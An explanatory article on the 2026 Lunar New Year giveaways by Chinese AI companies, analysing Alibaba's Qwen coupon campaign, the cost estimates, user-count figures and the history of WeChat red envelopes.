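# The 2026 Lunar New Year giveaways by Chinese AI companies

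## Red envelopes and chatbot apps before February 2026

Around the Lunar New Year of February 2026, four of China's largest internet companies paid people to use their AI chatbots. Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan for free orders and cash through its app, Qwen. Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan through Yuanbao and Baidu 500 million through Ernie, while ByteDance gave cash and gadgets to Doubao users during a televised New Year's Eve show. The Economist, in *China's AI giants are handing out cash to lure in users* (2026), put the value of the handouts at 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), well above the combined total for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. It reported that the giveaways were known locally as the "hongbao wars", after the red envelopes of cash given at the holiday. One outside firm estimated that Qwen had 203 million monthly users in February, about twice what Alibaba had claimed in mid-January.

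### The custom and the payment apps

Chinese families have given each other money in red envelopes for more than 500 years, according to *The red envelope war*, from the business school IMD. Older relatives typically give them to children and unmarried young people. *Gift Contagion in Online Groups* (2019), a study of digital envelopes, explains that the sum reflects how strong the giver thinks the relationship is, and that the recipient owes a favour (*renqing*) and should some day give money back.

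In August 2013, Tencent launched WeChat Pay, a payment service inside its messaging app WeChat, and needed users to link their bank accounts. In January 2014, it added digital red envelopes. Users could send money to a friend or to a group chat, where the first people to tap the envelope received shares of random size. The money went into a balance inside WeChat. Sending an envelope required a linked debit card, according to Hu's *Red e-envelope game a new test of Web-based merchandising* (2014), and so did moving the balance to a bank, according to TechNode's *WeChat Payment clear winner in Tencent Alibaba digital lucky money war* (2015). Recipients who wanted to send envelopes themselves or withdraw their money therefore had a reason to link a card.

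The widely cited figures from that first holiday are uncertain. The newsletter Pekingnology (2026) gives the usual account, in which more than 8 million people opened WeChat Pay and linked a card over seven days, and users claimed roughly 40 million envelopes. Lu (2021), in *How WeChat redefined rituals in a digital multiplatform age*, gives the same numbers but describes the 8 million only as users who exchanged envelopes. Hu's industry contacts guessed that users had linked about 100 million cards, which cannot be right if only 8 million took part. Tencent's early count, relayed by The Next Web (2014), was 5 million people and 20 million envelopes in the first two days, which fits the 8 million figure much better.

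A year later, in 2015, Tencent paid $7.7 million to sponsor the Spring Festival Gala, the variety show that China's state broadcaster airs on Lunar New Year's Eve, according to IMD. At set moments viewers shook their phones, and lucky ones received random sums or coupons from businesses such as JD.com and Huawei, worth 500 million yuan in all. TechNode reported 11 billion shakes. WeChat said that more than 1 billion envelopes went out that night, 200 times as many as the year before (Shi, 2015, *Tech speeds holiday cash gifts*).

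It is unclear how many of those people linked a card. TechNode described 200 million newly linked accounts as a rumour, and WeChat would not give a number. The venture capital firm a16z later repeated "more than 200 million" as fact. *The Digital Financial Services (DFS) Ecosystem*, from the United Nations' telecoms agency, ITU, eventually put the number of WeChat users with a linked financial account at over 300 million, so growth on that scale did happen at some point. Nobody outside Tencent can say how much of it came from one evening of phone-shaking.

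Alibaba had the most to lose, since its payment service, Alipay, led the market. It responded immediately in 2014, giving away 200 million yuan in envelopes over the same seven days, according to Pekingnology. In 2015, Alipay drew more than 100 million participants in the four days after New Year's Eve, but this did not stop WeChat. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, compared Tencent's move to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Alibaba outbid Tencent for the 2016 Gala with $41 million, and gave away another $123 million with its sponsors.

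One Alipay game that year had users collect five virtual cards for an equal share of a jackpot. Anyone who added ten friends in Alipay got three cards. IMD reports that 791,405 people completed the set and received about $42 each, and that users made 1.1 billion new friend connections. Tencent blocked people from sharing Alipay's envelopes on WeChat, but use of WeChat's own envelopes kept growing. South China Morning Post's *WeChat red envelopes help drive online payments use* reports 32.1 billion envelopes over the six-day holiday, ten times the 2015 count.

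The companies of 2026 had this history in mind. Pekingnology reports that Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told staff the aim was to repeat WeChat's breakthrough. "History is repeating," the analyst George Chen said in Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026). But people who try a chatbot can stop using it, whereas a bank card stays linked after the holiday.

### Four chatbots and the services beneath them

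Each of the four chatbots rests on a much larger service that its owner already ran.

On 15 January 2026, Alibaba (2026) announced that it had connected the Qwen app to the marketplace Taobao, the payment service Alipay, its travel site Fliggy and its map service Amap. Users could now order food and pay for it without leaving the conversation. Tencent's Yuanbao works inside WeChat and connects to WeChat Pay. ByteDance's Doubao appears as a contact that users can message in Douyin, the company's Chinese version of TikTok.

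Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, put Ernie into its existing search app while its rivals built new apps and tried to attract users to them, according to KrASIA's *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions*. The search app has roughly 700 million monthly users, according to Pekingnology. Ernie is easy to find there, but its users are hard to count.

### Daily, weekly and monthly users

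Nearly every claim about the giveaways is stated as a count of users, but the counts measure different things. An app's daily users are the different people (or devices) that open it at least once on a given day. Weekly and monthly users are counted the same way over a week or a month, so someone who opens the app thirty times in a month adds one to the monthly figure, the same as someone who opens it once.

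Suppose an app has 100 users who open it every day, so its daily and monthly user counts are both 100. The owner then offers free tea for nine days, and each day 100 new people claim it and never return. The daily count is 200 during the offer and 100 again the day after it ends, which averages 130 over a 30-day month. The monthly count is 1,000, because it includes the 100 regular users and the 900 people who came for the tea. The promotion has raised the average daily count by 30% and the monthly count tenfold without bringing the app any lasting users.

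The example is deliberately extreme, since some real newcomers do stay. But no one can work out how many from a monthly figure if the month included a giveaway.

### Where the apps stood

ByteDance launched Doubao in August 2023, and within a year it was China's most popular chatbot. QuestMobile, an outside research firm, estimated that it had 172 million monthly users in September 2025, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Integrates AI Chatbot With Taobao, Alipay* (2026). DeepSeek, the app of a startup whose model had surprised the industry in early 2025, was a distant second. The same two apps led QuestMobile's weekly figures for December, according to GMT8 Press' *In the domestic market, AI large models "dig powder* (2025).

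| App | Monthly users | Weekly users, December 2025 (QuestMobile, via GMT8 Press) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 172 million, September 2025 (QuestMobile, via Caixin) | 155 million |
| DeepSeek | 145 million, September 2025 (QuestMobile, via Caixin) | 81.56 million |
| Yuanbao | 32.9 million, September 2025 (QuestMobile, via Caixin) | 20.84 million |
| Qwen | over 100 million, January 2026 (Alibaba's own figure) | fifth place |
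| Ernie | over 200 million, January 2026 (Wall Street Journal, via KrASIA) | outside the top five |

Yuanbao owed much of its position to DeepSeek. Tencent built DeepSeek's model into the app in 2025, and daily users rose tenfold, according to Caixin's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). Advertising also helped Yuanbao reach its distant third place. Its advertising spending climbed from February 2025 and reached nearly 6 billion yuan by July, as KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* reports from the ad tracker AppGrowing. That was about six times what Tencent would give away at the New Year.

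Alibaba upgraded its chatbot app, Tongyi, and relaunched it as Qwen on 17 November 2025. Tongyi had lagged far behind Doubao, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Turns Qwen From Chatbot to AI Task Performer Across Its Ecosystem*. Alibaba (2025) announced 10 million downloads of Qwen in the first week. KrASIA reported that the app passed 30 million monthly users within 23 days, and by mid-January Alibaba claimed more than 100 million.

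Outside counts of Qwen's users were lower than Alibaba's. In the December week QuestMobile measured, Qwen ranked below Yuanbao, so it had fewer than 20.84 million weekly users. In early February it still had fewer than 10 million daily users, according to the data in Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU*. All of these figures could be true, since they come from different sources and different weeks. If they are, Qwen's average user opened it on at most about three days a month. Doubao's average user opened it on about 17 days a month, based on the 100 million daily users KrASIA reported for December and QuestMobile's count of 172 million monthly users.

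Baidu launched its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, before the other three, but has since lost ground to all of them. Ernie's figure of 200 million monthly users requires the most caution because, as Pekingnology points out, it counts people who clicked the Ernie button within Baidu search. These people were already using Baidu, and QuestMobile's ranking of standalone AI apps does not count them.

### Why the companies paid people to use free apps

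Chinese AI companies had almost no room left to cut prices, so they could undercut rivals only by paying customers. Most already offered their models at no charge, The Economist noted. Baidu had made Ernie free to everyone from 1 April 2025, according to Lim's *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* (2025), and the ordering features that Alibaba added to Qwen in January 2026 were also free. Some apps sold subscriptions, "but nobody's paying for them", an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China said in a podcast quoted in Semafor's *Chinese AI apps turn to cash handouts to lure users* (2026).

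The companies wanted people to use their apps routinely. An analysis from the Asia Society describes a race to become the "default AI entrance", the app that people open first when they need something. The company that owns this app can steer users towards shopping, travel and payments, where it can make money, and collect data on their behaviour to help improve its models. The New Year suited this goal because hundreds of millions of people were about to buy presents, book trips and send each other money anyway. Alibaba's free tea was meant to attract new users and, according to Michigan Public, to get people used to asking a chatbot to buy things.

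### Timeline

Most of these dates come from Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War to Win* (2026).

- **26 January:** Baidu starts giving out 500 million yuan in red envelopes, a day after it and Tencent announced their campaigns. Baidu's runs the longest, until 12 March, according to Pekingnology.
- **1 February:** Tencent starts its 1 billion yuan giveaway on Yuanbao.
- **2 February:** Alibaba announces a 3 billion yuan plan for Qwen, its largest Spring Festival campaign ever, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen app launches $420 million Spring Festival campaign* (2026).
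- **6 February:** Qwen's giveaway opens with 25-yuan coupons for tea and coffee. The app goes to the top of Apple's free download chart in China.
- **14 February:** China's market regulator summons seven large platform companies and warns them against excessive competition. The same day Qwen extends its offer by three days, with ten more 25-yuan coupons for each user, as Deep News' *Qianwen Extends Free Service by Three Days* reports.
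- **16 February:** On Lunar New Year's Eve the Gala airs with Doubao as a partner. ByteDance's prizes include 100,000 tech gifts and cash of up to 8,888 yuan, according to The Information.
- **17 February:** On New Year's Day Tencent's campaign ends. Alibaba says it will extend Qwen's promotions again.
- **3 March:** The New Year festivities close, and with them the last extension of Qwen's coupons.

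## How the total of 8 billion yuan is made up

The figure of 8 billion yuan matches an estimate by the American investment bank Morgan Stanley, which put the companies' combined spending at more than 8 billion. The three companies that announced budgets promised only 4.5 billion. Morgan Stanley added 1.5 billion for ByteDance, which announced no budget, and assumed that Alibaba spent 2 billion more than it had announced. The extra 2 billion for Alibaba is the weakest part of the estimate. Assuming a lower average discount on each Qwen order reduces the total to about 6 billion.

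### The announced budgets

Alibaba's 3 billion yuan was twice Tencent's 1 billion and Baidu's 500 million combined. *China puts tech freebies to the test during Lunar New Year* (Jones, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the three companies' total of 4.5 billion yuan ($649 million) and describes all of it as cash incentives.

That description fits Tencent, whose users could withdraw their red envelopes to their WeChat wallets, but not Alibaba, whose campaign centred on 25-yuan coupons. Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026) noted that Alibaba had promised "large red envelopes" without saying whether they would hold cash or coupons.

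If users claim all of Tencent's 1 billion yuan in cash, Tencent spends the full amount, but a coupon costs a company nothing until someone uses it. A coupon budget is therefore partly a forecast of how many people will use the coupons. Alibaba extended its coupons to 3 March, which could have pushed its spending over budget.

The sum of 4.5 billion yuan leaves out ByteDance, the owner of China's most popular chatbot, because the company gave no comparable total. ByteDance announced its cash and prizes on 10 February, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026).

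### Morgan Stanley's estimate

The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gives the fullest account of the bank's figures in *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (3 March 2026). The amounts below are in billions of yuan.

| Company | Announced budget | Morgan Stanley's figure | Basis of the figure | Costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 3 | 5 | About 200 million orders × 25 yuan | Brand marketing |
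| ByteDance | None | 1.5 | Value of about 100,000 prizes | Cash prizes, Gala sponsorship |
| Tencent | 1 | 1 | Announced budget | Advertising |
| Baidu | 0.5 | 0.5 | Announced budget | Advertising, television partnership |
| Total | 4.5 | 8 | | |

For Alibaba, the bank multiplied the number of orders that users placed through Qwen by the value of one coupon. The 5 billion yuan covers only this subsidy, not brand marketing, according to Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026). iTiger's *AI Battle Heats Up During Horse Year Spring Festival* reports that Alibaba's marketing included sponsoring four provincial television galas.

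The figure for ByteDance works out at about 15,000 yuan ($2,200) per prize. That is believable for a mix that ran from 3D printers to electric cars, but Wallstreetcn does not explain how the bank priced them. ByteDance may have paid less than the retail price if manufacturers wanted their products on national television. But the 1.5 billion yuan leaves out the cash that Doubao users won and whatever ByteDance paid for its role in the Gala. (The $41 million that Alibaba paid for the 2016 Gala is nearly 300 million yuan at 2026 exchange rates.) Morgan Stanley thought ByteDance had spent far more than the value of the prizes.

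The bank used the announced budgets for Tencent and Baidu. This assumes users claimed all the money and leaves out what the two companies spent on publicising the offers. Baidu, for instance, was the chief AI partner of Beijing Satellite TV's New Year gala.

Tencent's accounts give some idea of how much else it was spending. Its selling and marketing expenses rose by 44% to 11.3 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, mainly to promote AI apps and new games, according to the investing site Longport. That is about 3.5 billion yuan more than a year earlier. Even if half of the increase went on games, the rest would be well over the 1 billion yuan in red envelopes, though it would cover three months and several apps.

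Tencent (2026) also reported an operating profit of 75.6 billion yuan with its new AI products and 84.4 billion without them, so the products cost it a net 8.8 billion yuan in the quarter. This is a rough upper limit on what Tencent spent on Yuanbao, including computing and staff, because the figure also covers its Hy model and several coding and work assistants. The red envelopes came to about a ninth of the 8.8 billion.

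According to Wallstreetcn, Morgan Stanley's total also covers media exposure and the traffic that the companies steered to their chatbots from their other apps. This traffic has a cost because a company that advertises its own chatbot in its shopping app cannot sell that space to someone else. The four amounts in the table already add up to 8 billion yuan without media exposure and traffic, which are part of the reason the bank said "more than" 8 billion. Wallstreetcn gives no amount for either.

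### What if the average discount was smaller?

Qwen's orders account for five-eighths of the estimate, so an error there would affect the total most. Multiplying the number of orders by 25 yuan is accurate only if every order used a full coupon.

Many orders probably did not use the full 25 yuan. The coupon had no minimum spend and presumably could not take off more than the price of the purchase, so it was worth 15 yuan on a 15-yuan cup of tea. The Information equated 25 yuan with a bowl of noodles or a cup of coffee, and plenty of drinks cost less than that. Some orders may not have involved a coupon at all, because the 200 million figure counts orders completed through Qwen, including flights and hotel rooms, rather than coupons redeemed.

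If the average subsidy was 15 yuan, for example, 200 million orders cost 3 billion yuan instead of 5 billion, and the total for the four companies falls from 8 billion to 6 billion. Each 1-yuan reduction in the average lowers the total by 200 million yuan.

The true average discount is not public, but 15 yuan is Alibaba's announced budget of 3 billion yuan divided by 200 million orders. If Alibaba paid for all the discounts and they averaged more than 15 yuan, the coupons alone put it over budget.

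The estimate also leaves out some spending, because Morgan Stanley's order count stops on 23 February and users could spend coupons for eight more days. They placed about 80 million orders in the last 11 days of the count, or roughly 7 million a day. At that pace they would have placed another 58 million by 3 March, adding 1.5 billion yuan at 25 yuan per order or 0.9 billion at 15 yuan. These orders would raise the lower total to almost 7 billion yuan, but 58 million is probably too high, because orders had already slowed from about 17 million a day in the campaign's first week.

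### Who paid for the coupons?

Even a correct average would show only how much customers saved. The money for the discounts could have come from the unit that runs Qwen, from other Alibaba businesses such as Taobao's delivery service, or from the shops that made the tea. If shops had covered 5 yuan of each 25-yuan coupon, for example, customers would still have saved 5 billion yuan, but Alibaba would have spent only 4 billion.

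Alibaba's accounts do not settle this. In its results for January to March 2026, Alibaba reported sales and marketing expenses of 53.4 billion yuan, up from 36.2 billion a year earlier. It attributed the increase mainly to winning users for Qwen and to its "quick commerce" business, which delivers meals and groceries on demand, but did not say how much went to each. The division that then contained Qwen and many unrelated businesses lost 21.2 billion yuan, compared with 3.4 billion a year earlier. Alibaba attributed this partly to the cost of winning Qwen users, so that division bore at least some of the cost. The results do not mention any contribution from shops.

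Some of the subsidies may not appear under marketing, because Alibaba subtracts certain quick-commerce subsidies from revenue. Dolphin Research's *BABA* (2026), an analysis of the same results, argues that Alibaba recorded much of its spending on Qwen either this way or as a cost of goods sold. The evidence is that gross profit was nearly 10 billion yuan below analysts' forecasts, while marketing expenses grew less than in the previous quarter.

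Dolphin Research also says that Qwen's red envelopes and delivery vouchers probably cost more than 5 billion yuan. This is probably Morgan Stanley's estimate again, not independent support for it, because Dolphin Research credits the number to "foreign broker estimates" and Morgan Stanley is a foreign broker.

Elsewhere in the analysis, Dolphin Research says the New Year promotions caused a one-off loss of about 20 billion yuan, which is close to the division's entire loss. That figure cannot be right, because much of the division's loss must have come from the continuing cost of developing and promoting AI. Alibaba (2026) later moved Qwen into a new division with its AI laboratories, and this division lost 13.9 billion yuan between April and June, when there was no New Year campaign.

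### "Coupons worth 8bn yuan"

The Economist's *China's AI giants are handing out cash to lure in users* says that companies handed out "coupons worth 8bn yuan". If that number is Morgan Stanley's, the wording is imprecise, because only the 5 billion yuan for Qwen consists of coupons. The other 3 billion is cash and prizes, and the bank meant its total to include publicity too. The 5 billion is based on orders, so it leaves out coupons that Alibaba handed out but people never used.

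The Economist gives no source for the figure, but it probably came from Morgan Stanley. Wallstreetcn had published the bank's estimate nine days before The Economist's article of 12 March, and the announced budgets add up to little more than half of 8 billion yuan. If the figure is the bank's, The Economist reported a minimum for all kinds of promotion as an exact amount for one kind.

### Why the dollar figures differ

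Michigan Public reports Morgan Stanley's estimate as over $1.1 billion, while The Economist converts 8 billion yuan to $1.2 billion. The figures differ because of rounding and a small change in the exchange rate.

On 2 February, Reuters converted Alibaba's 3 billion yuan to $431 million, a rate of about 6.96 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, 8 billion yuan is $1.149 billion, which rounds to $1.1 billion. Later that month, the yuan had risen to about 6.87 to the dollar, and Pan and Goh, also writing for Reuters, converted the same 3 billion yuan to $436.95 million. At that rate, 8 billion yuan is $1.165 billion, which rounds to $1.2 billion, so "over $1.1 billion" is correct in both cases.

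### Where 80 billion yuan comes from

A total of 80 billion yuan has also circulated, apparently because of a translation error. Chinese counts large sums in *yi*, or units of 100 million, so 8 billion yuan is 80 *yi*. Translating *yi* as "billion" makes the sum ten times too large. A bilingual copy of The Economist's *China's AI giants are handing out cash to lure in users* prints the Chinese figure as 80亿元.

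The same mistake seems to have affected other English-language reports. iTiger puts Alibaba's spending at about 30 billion yuan, Tencent's at 10 billion and Baidu's at 5 billion, each ten times the announced budget. It also puts ByteDance's spending at over 10 billion yuan and converts this to $1.4 billion, so checking the conversion would not reveal a mistake in the yuan figure. Deep News' *AI Industry Chain Heats Up as Tech Giants Battle for Dominance* puts the four companies' incentives at about 50 billion yuan, roughly ten times their combined announced budgets.

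The companies' accounts also rule out the larger numbers. Alibaba and Tencent together reported less than 65 billion yuan in sales and marketing expenses for the whole first quarter, covering everything from food delivery to video games.

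## How Alibaba's Qwen turned coupons into orders

More than half of the giveaway spending, which Morgan Stanley put at 8 billion yuan, went on discounts for purchases through Qwen. To get a discount, customers had to ask the chatbot to place the order, a feature it had gained only in mid-January.

### Ordering a milk tea

From 6 February, anyone who installed Qwen or updated it received a 25-yuan coupon. More than 300,000 drinks shops accepted it, including Heytea, Nayuki and Luckin stores, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Pekingnology reports that the coupon worked only for orders placed in Qwen's chat box, not in ordinary delivery apps.

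The user typed or said something like "I want to order a milk tea", and the language model had to recognise this as an order and turn it into a search. The shops and menus came from Taobao Instant Commerce, Alibaba's existing fast-delivery service (also called Taobao Flash Sale in English-language reports). According to Michigan Public, drinks from nearby shops then appeared in the chat, and the user chose one and told Qwen how they liked it. If the user wanted less sugar and no ice, the model had to match those words to the shop's options.

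The remaining steps relied mostly on services that Alibaba already had. Qwen had Alipay users' locations and delivery addresses. Alibaba (2026) said when it introduced the feature that Taobao Instant Commerce applied any available discount automatically and that Alipay took the payment inside the conversation once the user had explicitly confirmed it. With the coupon, a 20-yuan tea was free and a 30-yuan tea cost 5 yuan. The shop then made the drink and a courier delivered it, as with any other delivery order.

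The chatbot therefore replaced the menus and buttons of a delivery app, while everything behind them stayed the same. The Hangzhou government's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026) reports that a typical purchase took two or three conversational turns, less than half the number needed in an ordinary app. This comparison is hard to interpret because people tap through an ordinary app rather than take turns with it.

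Tea was also one of the few things users could buy without leaving Qwen. When Wu Jia, the Alibaba vice-president in charge of the app, demonstrated it in January, Qwen ordered 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain and paid for them in the chat. At first, payment in the chat worked only for Taobao Instant Commerce. Qwen could recommend some other goods from Taobao, but users had to go to Taobao to buy them.

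### Coupons for inviting friends

A user who persuaded someone new to install Qwen got another 25-yuan coupon, and so did the newcomer. Alibaba capped each person at 21 coupons, worth up to 525 yuan in total. The cap presumably allowed one coupon for updating the app and 20 for inviting people who did not yet have Qwen.

Under the rule, a user who installed Qwen without an invitation cost Alibaba up to 25 yuan, while an invited user cost up to 50 yuan because the friend who invited them also got a coupon. These figures assume that newcomers did not get a separate coupon for installing the app. *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen, 2026) reports that users who invited three friends in one day also entered a draw for prizes worth up to 10,000 yuan. WeChat blocked direct links, so the invitations had to spread without them.

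### The first day and the outage

Alibaba expected about 1 million orders on 6 February and got 15 million, according to Wu in Deep News' *Qianwen President Wu Jia*. The company started at midnight by releasing only 50,000 coupons, which were supposed to last until 6 a.m. Users claimed them all in eight minutes, and people were still ordering at one and two in the morning.

Once the full campaign opened, Qwen took 1 million orders within three hours, 5 million within five and 10 million within nine. Orders averaged 2 million an hour, or more than 550 a second, between the third and fifth hours, then slowed to 1.25 million an hour over the next four. The slowdown may have been partly a natural lull, but the app was also struggling by then.

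Users in several parts of China could not open the campaign page that day, and an Alibaba official told Chen that the company was "urgently adding resources". Wu acknowledged that requests to AI assistants were more varied than those to traditional services and needed much more computing. When someone orders through a chatbot, a large model has to process each message before the delivery service can act.

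The trouble continued on Sunday 8 February, when Qwen's account on the social network Weibo announced that the app was overloaded and asked users to give it a break. By Monday it had temporarily stopped issuing coupons, according to *Qwen hits capacity* (2026), a Reuters report in Malay Mail. Repeated attempts to buy something that day produced differently worded refusals, one of which began, "Everyone's enthusiasm for experiencing AI shopping is too high!" The chatbot told shoppers they could still use their coupons until 28 February.

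The problems did not keep people away for long. Qwen took more than 120 million orders from 6 to 11 February, according to Wang (2026) on Alibaba's own news site. Excluding the 15 million on the first day, orders averaged about 21 million a day over the next five days, which included the weekend of the overload.

Tea shops had a harder time because Alibaba could add computing power but not shop staff. Caixin published a photograph from the first day of couriers queuing outside a shop in Zhengzhou. GDN Online reported that the surge forced bubble-tea shops across China to close, though it is unclear how many closed or for how long. Even if all 15 million first-day orders were for drinks, they averaged only about 50 for each of the 300,000 shops. The orders must have been very unevenly spread, with popular shops getting far more.

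### From drinks to flights

Alibaba had planned to extend the campaign beyond tea. Its 2 February announcement promised free orders for New Year shopping, cinema tickets, flights and hotels, according to TechNode. The first coupons covered food, drinks and New Year goods. From 6 February, Alibaba also connected Qwen to its grocery chain Freshippo, its online store Tmall Supermarket and its ticketing platform Damai.

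The first round of coupons ended on 12 February. Alibaba had planned to follow it with cash red envelopes of up to 2,888 yuan, but on 14 February it announced more coupons as well. An unnamed Qwen source told Deep News that many users wanted to try other things the app could do.

| | First coupons | Second coupons |
|---|---|---|
| When users could claim them | 6–12 February | 14–17 February |
| What they covered | Food, drinks and New Year goods | The same, plus cinema tickets, attractions, hotels and flights |
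| Most per person | 21 (525 yuan) | 10 (250 yuan) |
| Last day to use them | 23 February, later 28 February, then 3 March | 30 April |

Someone who reached both limits could have collected 31 coupons worth 775 yuan.

Wallstreetcn says that Alibaba extended the coupon deadline from 23 to 28 February and then to 3 March, but does not say which coupons this applied to. Deep News says that the second batch was valid until 30 April from the start, so the extensions most likely applied to the first batch. If so, people could still use second-batch coupons for eight weeks after the festivities ended.

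Buying a ticket worked much like buying tea. Deep News gives the example of a user who asks for a next-day ticket to Hanshan Temple, a tourist sight in Suzhou. Qwen looks up tickets on Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site, warns that Saturday will be busy and suggests going in the morning. The user still has to tap a booking card, select the tickets and pay, with the coupon taken off the price.

Travellers could combine the coupons with discounts of up to 300 yuan per purchase from more than 40 travel brands, including China Eastern Airlines and Shanghai Disney Resort. Alibaba also promised taxi rides, phone top-ups and shopping on Taobao. The Taobao shopping was not ready until after the holiday. In its results in May, Alibaba said that it had fully integrated its e-commerce services into Qwen.

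On 15 February, Wu said that spending on the campaign had already gone well beyond the budget, according to Deep News. This makes it more likely that the final cost was close to Morgan Stanley's figure of 5 billion yuan.

### What people bought

The order and buyer figures below all come from Alibaba, including those that Morgan Stanley and the Hangzhou government repeated. QuestMobile estimates only how many people open an app, so its data can't be used to verify these figures.

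| Alibaba's figure | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Orders through Qwen | Over 120 million | 6–11 February |
| Orders through Qwen | About 200 million | 6–23 February |
| Milk teas | 55.2 million | To 23 February |
| Fruit teas | 35.2 million | To 23 February |
| Coffees | 11.4 million | To 23 February |
| People buying through AI for the first time | Over 130 million | To 17 February |
| People aged 60 and over who placed orders | Over 4 million | To 23 February |
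| People aged 60 and over buying online for the first time | 1.56 million | 6–11 February |

Published figures differ slightly. Alibaba's results, posted on Alibaba Cloud's site, give "nearly 200 million" orders, while a Global Travel Media article about Fliggy gives "over 200 million". Wallstreetcn reports that the first 120 million orders were placed by 12 February, while Wang gives 11 February. The early average is therefore about 17 million orders a day by Wallstreetcn's dates and 20 million by Wang's.

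The three kinds of drink add up to about 102 million cups. Even if every cup was a separate order, drinks made up only about half of the 200 million orders, assuming both counts cover the same period. At least 98 million orders were therefore for something else, although the campaign became famous for free tea. Alibaba gave few details about these orders. The Hangzhou government mentions more than 3,000 tonnes of eggs, or roughly 50 million, which suggests that many people spent their coupons on ordinary groceries.

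Nearly half of the orders came from counties and rural areas, where roughly half of China's population lives, so Qwen's buyers were spread fairly evenly between large cities and the rest of the country. That would be a good result for a new technology, though the timing probably helped, because many people who work in large cities return to their home towns for the New Year. An order they placed there would presumably count as coming from a county.

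Older people made up only four million, or about 3%, of the 130 million first-time AI shoppers, although people aged 60 and over are more than a fifth of China's population. The 1.56 million who bought something online for the first time are interesting because talking to a chatbot could be easier for them than using a shopping app. But it is unclear how Alibaba knows that they had never bought anything from another company. Some of these orders may have come from grandchildren, who could get an extra coupon by installing Qwen on a grandparent's phone.

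### The rises in travel bookings

Alibaba's largest reported increases were for travel and tickets. Bookings through Qwen rose from the previous month by 540% for flights, 161% for hotels and 2,429% for tourist attractions, according to Wallstreetcn. KrASIA's *Qwen sees 130 million AI shoppers* reports a 372-fold rise in cinema tickets, based on data Alibaba released on 17 February. In China's smaller cities the rise was 782-fold, according to GMT8 Press.

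None of these reports gives the starting level, so a 372-fold rise in cinema ticket sales could mean growth from 100 tickets to 37,200 or from 10,000 to 3.72 million. The starting level was probably very low, because Alibaba had connected Damai to Qwen only that month and the big New Year films had not yet opened. Travel was also booming without any help from chatbots. China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026) reports that Fliggy's ticket bookings through all channels were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and that hotel stays were up by 75%.

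Still, the travel bookings could be better evidence than the tea. China Daily puts the average flight booked through AI at more than 700 yuan and the average hotel at nearly 300 yuan a night. A 25-yuan coupon takes less than 4% off the flight and about 8% off one night in the hotel. Spending 675 yuan of your own money through a chatbot takes more trust than accepting a free drink. Some of these travellers also got the larger discounts from airlines and hotels, so price may have mattered more than the coupon alone suggests. Without the number of bookings, nobody outside Alibaba can say whether thousands or millions of people booked this way.

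### Would people let a chatbot shop for them?

Wu rejected the idea that the campaign was just an aggressive subsidy. Wu argued that ordering tea might look simple but was the first time AI had really taken part in people's decisions and purchases.

The 200 million orders show that ordering by chat works on a large scale, at least once the servers can handle the load. They are much weaker evidence that people preferred it to other ways of ordering. The coupon was valid only in the chat, so people were choosing between a free tea from a chatbot and a tea they had to pay for. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who spoke to Michigan Public, took the free tea and then went back to Doubao.

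Many people seem to have done something similar, judging by Alibaba's own numbers. If 130 million people had bought something by 17 February and orders totaled 200 million by 23 February, at most 70 million were repeat orders. So at least 60 million people, nearly half of the buyers, ordered exactly once. The average was about 1.5 orders per person, far below the maximum of 31 coupons per user but close to the one or two that people could get without inviting anyone. This is what one would expect if most people ordered only when they had a coupon.

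Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay, said its AI payment service had passed 100 million users during the holiday and 120 million transactions in February, or about 1.2 transactions per user. The transaction count is well below Qwen's 200 million orders, perhaps because orders fully covered by a coupon did not count as payments, or because Ant was announcing a milestone rather than a final total.

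None of this rules out a lasting habit, since people had less than three weeks to form one. Wu said Alibaba was watching how often people used the phrase "Qwen, help me", and GMT8 Press reports that they had used it 5 billion times by 17 February. Purchases can explain only a small share of that, since even 200 million purchases, at three turns each, would take only 600 million messages. The rest must include questions unrelated to shopping, searches people gave up on and, presumably, many repeated attempts to get a tea while the app was overloaded.

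It is also unclear how much of the shopping the chatbot did, since the user chose the drink, picked the shop and approved the payment. A bad choice meant only a disappointing tea, which may have been free. People would need to trust a chatbot much more to let it choose a washing machine or spend money without asking, and the tea orders are little evidence of whether they do.

Experience in the United States gives some reason for doubt. In October 2025, Walmart announced that people would be able to buy its products inside ChatGPT. *Alibaba's latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce* (Lin, 2026) cites a Wired report in which a Walmart executive said that shoppers were a third as likely to buy there as when they clicked through to a website. ChatGPT did bring in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines. People seemed happy to find products through a chatbot but seemed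 to prefer paying elsewhere.

Fliggy claims a better result, saying that the share of people who go on to buy flights, train tickets and attraction tickets through its AI is now comparable to the share at long-established travel sites, according to Global Travel Media. It gives no numbers. Holiday discounts may have helped, and a train ticket is easier to buy by chat than a basket of groceries because the traveller usually already knows the route and date.

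Offering the same tea at the same price in Qwen and in the Taobao app would show which one people choose. Alibaba could provide most of the same evidence by publishing Qwen's daily orders for May, after the last coupons had expired.

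## Cash draws and television: Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu

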